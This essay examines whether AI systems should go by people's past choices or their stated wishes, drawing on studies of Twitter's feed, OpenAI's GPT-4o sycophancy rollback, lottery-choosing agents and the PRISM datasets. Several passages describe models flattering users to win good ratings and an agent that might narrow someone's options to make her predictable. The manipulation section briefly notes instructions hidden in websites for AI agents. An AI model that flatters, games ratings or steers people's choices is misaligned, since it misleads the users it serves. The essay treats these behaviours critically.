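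### What Twitter's users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) directly compares engagement with users' own reports. The researchers recruited 806 US Twitter users in February 2023 and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

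The table shows how the algorithm's selection differed from the most recent tweets, in standard deviations, a measure of how much tweets ordinarily vary.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger that authors expressed | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about their own political opponents | −0.17 |
| Readers' wish to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
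| Readers' wish to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. An observer who followed the choice standard would conclude that they preferred its selection. Across all tweets, people also said they preferred it, but only slightly. When it came to politics, the algorithm chose tweets that people were less likely to say they wanted. So engagement was some guide to stated preferences, but it was misleading for the tweets that made people angriest.

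Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each person, made up of the ten tweets the person most wanted to see out of the roughly twenty collected. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, mostly because it left out tweets from the other political side and tweets hostile to the reader's own. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Someone could reasonably worry about what such a feed would do to public debate and question whether a company should give people what they want, but this doesn't show that the survey measured their wants badly.

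The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. People may also judge tweets differently when they answer questions about each one than when they scroll, and some may have been reluctant to admit enjoying angry posts. The audit captured a single moment, so it can't show lasting effects. An experiment on Facebook and Instagram that changed people's feeds for up to three months found no significant effect on their hostility towards political opponents.

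### Thumbs up for flattery

A company that runs a chatbot can ask users to rate each answer. OpenAI lets people give ChatGPT's answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and in April 2025 it added these ratings to the signals it used to train an update of its GPT-4o model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

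Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations, which looked good, and gave the model to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. The user trials tracked ratings, choices between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test specifically measured flattery. OpenAI trusted the users' response over the testers' doubts and released the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday the 27th, feedback and early usage had convinced the company that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

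The company believes the ratings probably contributed, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It also changed several other things at the same time, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and thinks the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. The episode therefore doesn't show what the ratings alone would have done.

A thumbs-up is a very short report, and in the trials of the GPT-4o update both reports and choices favoured the update, so the case does not simply show choices misleading OpenAI where words would have corrected it. People gave both soon after reading an answer. A user who asks whether to leave her job may enjoy hearing that her plan is brilliant and give the answer a thumbs-up, although she asked in order to find the plan's flaws. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's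 admission that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* adds that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, too many for one default personality to suit them all. The company planned to give users more control, add tests for flattery, and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when users' ratings look good.

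## Choices or instructions: which should guide an AI system

People who want an AI agent to act for them can show it their past choices or tell it what they want. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compares the two methods using lotteries.

Ellis and Huang asked 267 adults in the United States to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. With those choices still on view, the participants wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose lotteries on their behalf. Later they made their own choices in 13 new but similar pairs. For each person, Ellis and Huang set up two agents using Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. One agent received the 13 earlier choices and the other received the written instructions. Participants had a reason to choose and write carefully, because their bonus came from a lottery that they or one of the agents had picked.

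| What the agent knew | Later choices it predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's own instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote after seeing the person's choices | 73% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |

Choices guided an agent more accurately than people's own instructions did, by a statistically reliable but small margin of about one decision in 33. The margin looks larger when compared with the gains over guessing with no information, which were 6 percentage points for instructions and 9 for choices. Two choices were enough to match the instructions if they came from difficult pairs, or from pairs designed to expose departures from expected utility theory. Two choices from easy pairs, in which one lottery was clearly better, raised accuracy only to 68 percent.

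Much of the gap seems to come from the difficulty of writing good instructions. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's. When Ellis and Huang repeated the exercise with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT's own instructions did no better than people's, but it predicted 74 percent of choices when given Claude's. So written instructions can convey nearly all the information in the choices, though people and some models have difficulty writing such instructions.

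Some preferences are hard to put into a short rule. Suppose a woman prefers 30 for certain to an 80 percent chance of 45. Someone then divides both chances by four, and she prefers a 20 percent chance of 45 to a 25 percent chance of 30. If *u* is her utility and *u*(0) is 0, her first choice implies that

*u*(30) > 0.8*u*(45),

and her second implies that 0.25*u*(30) < 0.2*u*(45), which is the same comparison with the sign reversed. Expected utility theory rules this out, but people often choose this way. If she writes "I like to play it safe", an agent will get her second choice wrong, whereas her two choices show both halves of the pattern. Ellis and Huang counted up to four reversals like this for each person. The two agents did about equally well for people with none. Each further reversal went with a fall of 4.1 points in the accuracy of the agent that had instructions, and 2.6 points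 in the accuracy of the agent that had choices.

The average also hides large differences between people. The agent with choices did better for 46 percent of them, the agent with instructions did better for 28 percent, and the two tied for the rest. People could not reliably tell which agent served them better. When Ellis and Huang had them pick one to act for them, 56 percent of those for whom the choice made a difference picked the more accurate agent, which is not significantly better than chance.

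Ellis and Huang also gave some agents both kinds of information. When choices and instructions pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49 percent of the time. They suggest that the difference comes from the companies' training methods, since Anthropic relies more on written principles and OpenAI on people's ratings, but they did not test this explanation. Someone who gives an agent both her past choices and her instructions is relying on a rule for resolving conflicts between them that she probably doesn't know.

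### Later choices as the yardstick

Ellis and Huang judged both agents by people's later choices, so their experiment can't show that people want what they choose. A man might write "always take the higher average payment" and then, on the eleventh pair, misread a number and take the lower one. The agent given his instructions would predict the choice he meant to make, and the researchers would count that as an error. If he regularly misreads such pairs, the agent given his choices can learn the habit and predict the mistake correctly. The instructions might do better under a different standard, such as which lottery he would pick after someone had explained both.

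Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when present bias or a wish to look good makes what they say differ from what they choose. This matters less for lotteries than for Ruth's evenings, because few people feel tempted by a 20 percent chance of 45.

Single choices are also a noisy measure of what people want. In a study by Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Americans read pairs of invented life stories and chose which life they would prefer for themselves. The stories varied in income, length of life, hardship at work and much else. When people saw the same pair four weeks later, they made the same choice 74 percent of the time. The researchers model people as answering at random about 30 percent of the time. If so, even an agent that knew exactly what someone wanted would predict only about 85 percent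 of her answers, because it would get half of the random ones wrong.

That study mainly tested whether a language model can predict what people want from life without watching or asking any particular person. Two people who read the same pair of stories agreed 61 percent of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a given person about two-thirds of the time, so it predicted that person's choice better than another person's choice did. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that it picked the life most people really preferred in 86 to 92 percent of pairs. But giving the model information about a person's age, family and attitudes to work, money and risk did not meaningfully improve its predictions.

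A model with this kind of knowledge can make a good first guess, but that guess would be a poor substitute for evidence about the individual. The researchers estimate that, after removing noise, on average one person in five prefers the life that the majority would turn down. Claude's 65 percent, achieved with no information about the lottery players, has the same limitation because it reflects what most people choose.

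### Broad priorities and specific requests

People usually guide chatbots by filling in settings, writing requests and rating answers. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined how well people's stated priorities match their ratings, using PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. In the paper's sample, 1,396 people first rated how important seven qualities of an AI's answers were to them, including factuality, creativity and safety. They then held conversations in which up to four models answered the same opening message, and rated a total of 29,347 answers.

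The researchers first measured each quality from the text of the answers. People who prioritised a quality did not, on average, give detectably higher ratings to answers that scored well on these measures. This is weak evidence that people don't want what they say they want, because the measures were crude. The one for factual and informative answers counted numbers and capitalised words, and its scores were almost unrelated to how factual readers found an answer.

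Chen, Zheng and Zhu then replaced the text measures with other participants' opinions of each model, and a link appeared. People who cared relatively more about creativity, for example, tended to give relatively higher ratings to models that others found creative. The link disappeared when the researchers paired each priority with opinions about a different quality, so it did not simply reflect a liking for good models. Averaging over many raters may account for part of the improvement, but the result shows the risk of inferring a conflict between words and choices from a measure that doesn't capture what people meant.

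Answer length had the strongest influence on ratings, although the survey never mentioned it. An answer one standard deviation longer than the alternatives received about 5.6 more points on a 100-point scale. Comparing people's broad priorities with one another did not show who valued length most, but looking at their specific requests did. People who had asked for shorter answers in one in five of their other conversations gave length about 1.2 points less weight.

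That still leaves a clear preference for longer answers. A company that followed the choice standard would conclude that she should get them, whatever she had asked for. But she may have rated the longer answers highly because they contained something she needed, and she might have liked the same content better in half the words. Nobody offered her that option, so her ratings can't show whether she would have chosen it. Her request is better evidence on this point.

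*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) studied what 1,500 people in the same dataset wrote when asked how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most popular request, made by 49 percent of people, while most other values were each requested by fewer than a quarter. Some of those who asked for truthfulness wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion and some wanted unpopular views, so an instruction to be truthful leaves a lot for an AI to work out. On the other hand, many people distinguished what an AI should do by default from what it should do on request, which they couldn't have expressed by rating one answer above another.

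Choices are a better guide than stated preferences for predicting taste in fine detail. *LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 60 readers about their habits and tastes, then had each choose between 100 pairs of short literary passages. A model trained on 90 of a reader's choices predicted about 76 percent of the rest, although this figure is slightly inflated because the researchers kept the version of each model that scored best on the test. Fifteen choices were enough to reach roughly 70 percent, while methods based on the survey answers reached 62 or 63 percent at most.

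This result is weaker evidence against stated preference than it first appears. A reader who says she likes crime novels has not said which of two 150-word extracts she will enjoy. Her choices also had no consequences, since she received no more of what she picked, so Chung and colleagues in effect compared general reports with specific ones. They found that the specific ones were more informative about specific passages.

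In a follow-up to PRISM, 530 of its participants talked with four versions of a model from Meta's Llama family without knowing which was which. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, report how often people preferred each version's first reply:

| Version of the model | Share of first choices |
|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's ratings, with an adjustment for the person's own | 31.8% |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% |
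| No further training | 22.0% |
| Given a written description of the person | 17.7% |

Most of the benefit came from learning what people in general like. Adjusting to the individual added about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale after longer conversations. The poor result for written descriptions doesn't show that words are a bad guide, because some descriptions gave only facts such as age and employment, while others summarised the person's earlier ratings as well as their writing. The versions that used descriptions also gave shorter replies, which explains much of their disadvantage.

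The trained versions flattered people more, and people rated flattering replies higher than other replies of the same length. Different kinds of choice also gave conflicting results. Kirk and colleagues recorded which model people spoke to first and how much they wrote to each. The model that came out best on these signals matched the one people explicitly preferred only 30 to 39 percent of the time, compared with about 25 percent by chance. An engineer who wants to follow revealed preferences must therefore decide whether to rely on how much people type or on the ratings they give. People's written wishes were fairly stable by comparison. Two years after describing how an AI should behave, 92 percent of participants agreed that the description still reflected their preferences.

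### What a system should aim at

Someone who accepts all of these results could still ask why an AI system should serve preferences at all. The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in 2020 that engineers could align a system with several different targets. According to *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026), Gabriel's targets include instructions, preferences, interests and values. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also cite him for intentions and desires.

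In an example from Ellis and Huang, a traveller instructs an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. Her intention may be to reach Washington without overspending, and her past bookings may show a preference for short stopovers. It may be in her interest to arrive rested, and if she worries about the climate, her values might favour a video call. An agent could satisfy her instruction, intention, preference, interest or values without satisfying the others.

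Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued in 2024 against making preferences the target of AI alignment. According to Li, they object to the assumption that preferences express values and that a system aligned with people's preferences will therefore be aligned with their values. Preferences can be superficial or fleeting, and one person's preferences are a poor basis for a system that serves many. They propose that AI systems should be more like tools built for a purpose, and should follow norms that the people affected could agree on. For instance, a travel agent should confirm a booking before spending money the client can't get back. This norm protects the client even if she has never thought about refunds.

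The proposal works well for questions that neither a person's words nor her choices address, and for systems whose decisions affect other people. It is less of an alternative to preferences when the system acts for one adult in her own affairs. A good travel agent, for example, has to find out what her client wants, so following the norms of the job still means relying on the client's words and bookings.

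In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says that its goal is to benefit humanity, but that its models should follow a chain of instructions from OpenAI, developers and users rather than pursue that goal on their own. Many of the rules in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) are defaults that users can override. OpenAI also warns against taking instructions too literally, giving the example of an assistant that is told to "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced an earlier version, OpenAI adds that its models should try to understand a user's goals, clarify uncertain details and avoid steering users with an agenda. In Gabriel's terms, OpenAI wants its models to follow instructions, interpreted in light of intentions.

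Anthropic puts more emphasis on values. *Claude's Constitution*, which it released in January 2026, describes the values and behaviour it intends for Claude. Anthropic calls the document the final authority on its vision for the model, but warns that Claude may not always live up to it. A developer's rules are thus also a stated preference, and only tests of the model can show how closely its behaviour matches them.

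### Four rules and three cases

When a person's words and choices conflict, an AI system could follow the choices, follow the words, or ask. It could also take its goals from the person's words and use their choices to fill in the details. Three invented cases show the consequences of these rules.

- **The flight.** The cheapest ticket to Washington costs 900 and involves a 26-hour stopover. Another costs 980 with a stopover of three hours. The traveller asked for the cheapest, but she has never booked a stopover longer than five hours. Neither ticket is refundable.
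- **The groceries.** A man tells a delivery service that he is on a diet and wants no sweets in his weekly order. He has bought two packets of biscuits every week for a year.
- **The blocked site.** On Sunday a student asks her AI assistant to keep her off a video site until her exam on Friday. On Wednesday evening she asks for access.

| Rule | Flight | Groceries | Blocked site |
|---|---|---|---|
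| Choices prevail | buys the 980 ticket | orders biscuits | opens the site |
| Words prevail | buys the 900 ticket | leaves out biscuits | has two conflicting instructions |
| Ask when they conflict | asks about the stopover | asks about biscuits | asks, and she repeats her request |
| Words set goals, choices fill in detail | buys the 980 ticket | leaves out biscuits, keeps his usual brands | has two conflicting goals |

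Letting past choices override instructions works well for the flight, unless the traveller's employer paid for her earlier trips. It fails for the groceries, because people often give an instruction when they want to change what they have been doing. The man's order history comes from before his diet. Fifty-two weeks of biscuit orders are good evidence that he likes biscuits and will probably miss them, but little evidence of whether he has decided to stop.

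If the system follows instructions, the man gets his diet, and the traveller may spend 26 hours in an airport. She probably said "cheapest" because she was thinking of ordinary flights. The system's mistake is to read her words without the assumptions behind them, and her bookings are good evidence of those assumptions. Someone who follows the report standard can accept this use of her choices, since they help establish what she meant.

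Asking is the obvious remedy when a mistake would be expensive. Let *q* be the chance that the system's best guess is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, and *c* the cost of interrupting the person. If her answer would settle the matter, asking is worthwhile when

*qL* > *c*.

Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the traveller is short of money and really wants the 900 ticket. If a wrong booking would cost her 80, the expected loss is 16, far more than a minute of her time is likely to be worth, so the system should ask her. If the system is equally unsure which yoghurt the man wants and a mistake would cost him 0.50, the expected loss is 0.10, and it should order the usual one.

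The formula assumes that asking does no harm beyond the interruption. A weekly message asking the man whether he wants biscuits after all would break this assumption, because it would keep reminding him of biscuits. The service could instead ask once, when he announces the diet, what it should do about the things he usually buys. Asking the student again on Wednesday would be useless, since she has just told the assistant what she wants.

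The AI system handles the groceries best if it takes the man's goals from what he says and the details from what he has chosen before. His past purchases can determine how much bread to order and which yoghurt, but they can't justify ordering biscuits again, because he has ruled them out. The results on AI ratings give this division some support, since specific requests tracked ratings where broad priorities did not, and choices predicted fine details of taste better than survey answers did.

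The boundary between goals and details is not always clear. For example, the man also buys orange juice every week, and he may or may not count it as a sweet. The rule doesn't settle such cases, so the service should ask him. The rule also has to allow for exceptions. If he tells the service to add biscuits for his daughter's birthday, it should add them to that order and leave the diet in place.

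This rule is harder to apply to the flight than it appears from the table. If price is the traveller's goal and comfort a detail, buying the 980 ticket puts the detail ahead of the goal. To justify buying it, the system has to suppose that she has a broader goal, such as a reasonable journey at a low price. That is plausible if the ticket costs 80 more, but much less so if it costs 500 more. Because the tickets are not refundable, the system should ask her even if it is fairly confident.

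None of the rules settles the student's case, because she has given two sincere instructions and each is also a choice. If the assistant always follows the latest instruction, her request on Sunday was pointless, since she made it knowing she would want access later. If it follows the earlier one, it keeps an adult from something she is asking for now. She may want access because she is bored with revision, or because her teacher posted a lecture on the site that afternoon.

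The assistant can't easily follow the decision she would endorse on reflection, because it would have to predict that decision, and on Friday she might approve of the block only because the exam went well. The best time to resolve the conflict is Sunday, when the assistant can ask what it should do if she changes her mind. She might choose access for a purpose that she has to name, or a 20-minute wait, like the delays that commitment devices often include. If she left no terms, the assistant can't tell a craving from a change of plan, and she never agreed to let it judge, so it should remind her of what she said and then open the site.

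### Manipulation

These rules assume that a person's preferences exist before the system acts on them, but a system that learns from people can also change those preferences. Suppose that engineers judge a booking agent by how often it correctly predicts a traveller's choices, as Ellis and Huang judged theirs. The agent can improve its score by learning more about her, or by showing her flights from only one airline, which makes her choice of airline very easy to predict. Training for a high score rewards both methods, so the agent may come to restrict her options without anyone intending it.

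A system that follows people's words can still influence what they say through its choice of wording or which option it mentions first, and people are not always aware of what moved them. It can also flatter them, as the trained models in PRISM-X did, and then receive their sincere approval. Other parties can interfere by hiding instructions for an AI agent in a website, as OpenAI warns in the *Model Spec*, so a system has to establish whose words it is following before it gives them priority.

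Li describes a proposal by Edelman and colleagues that could help. It distinguishes "thin" values, which come with little justification, from "thick" ones, which come with reasons why they should guide anyone. A system that serves thin values may entrench wants that arose from manipulation or addiction. The distinction is also useful in small matters. If the man explains that he is avoiding sweets because of his blood sugar, the service has a reason to leave out the orange juice. It would have no such reason if he said he was avoiding them because he dislikes crumbs on the sofa.

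Reasons are not a complete defence, because a persuasive system could supply those too. A better check would use evidence the system could not have influenced. Developers could ask people what they want from an assistant before they use it, and compare their answers with how they use it a year later. If someone asked for blunt criticism and now mostly receives praise, either she has changed her mind or the system has drifted towards what she rewards. Her original answer doesn't have to prevail, but the difference is a reason to ask her whether she has changed her mind.

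### Paternalism

Critics of paternalism object to overruling adults for their own good, and any of the four rules can lead a system to do this. A grocery service overrules the man if it decides from his choices that he isn't serious about his diet, and an assistant overrules the student if it refuses to open the site because of what she said. A system that asks can also be paternalistic if it keeps asking until it gets the answer its developer thinks best.

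The objection is weaker when the person set the restriction herself and knows how to lift it. A student who chose a 20-minute wait can hardly complain that the assistant invented it. A developer that imposed the same wait on everyone who opened a video site in the evening would be relying on its own view of how people should spend their time. The wait might help many people, and some would welcome it, but the developer could not defend it by saying that users had asked for it.

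People also care how a system learns about them. Participants in PRISM-X gave an average acceptability score of 74 out of 100 to methods based on what they had deliberately told the system, including their ratings of its answers. Methods that drew conclusions from things like chat histories or psychological traits scored 52. This distinction differs from the one between words and choices, since rating an answer is a kind of choice. People seemed to want to know that they were giving the system information and to decide what it was.

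Respecting people's wish for an agent that follows their own rule can reduce accuracy. Many participants in the lottery experiment picked the agent that predicted their choices less well, and a developer could have raised the average score by ignoring their picks. But the score measures agreement with later choices, and people can reasonably want an agent that follows the rule they wrote even if it is less accurate. A developer who thinks participants have misjudged the agents can show each person what each agent would have chosen in several earlier lotteries, then let the person pick again.
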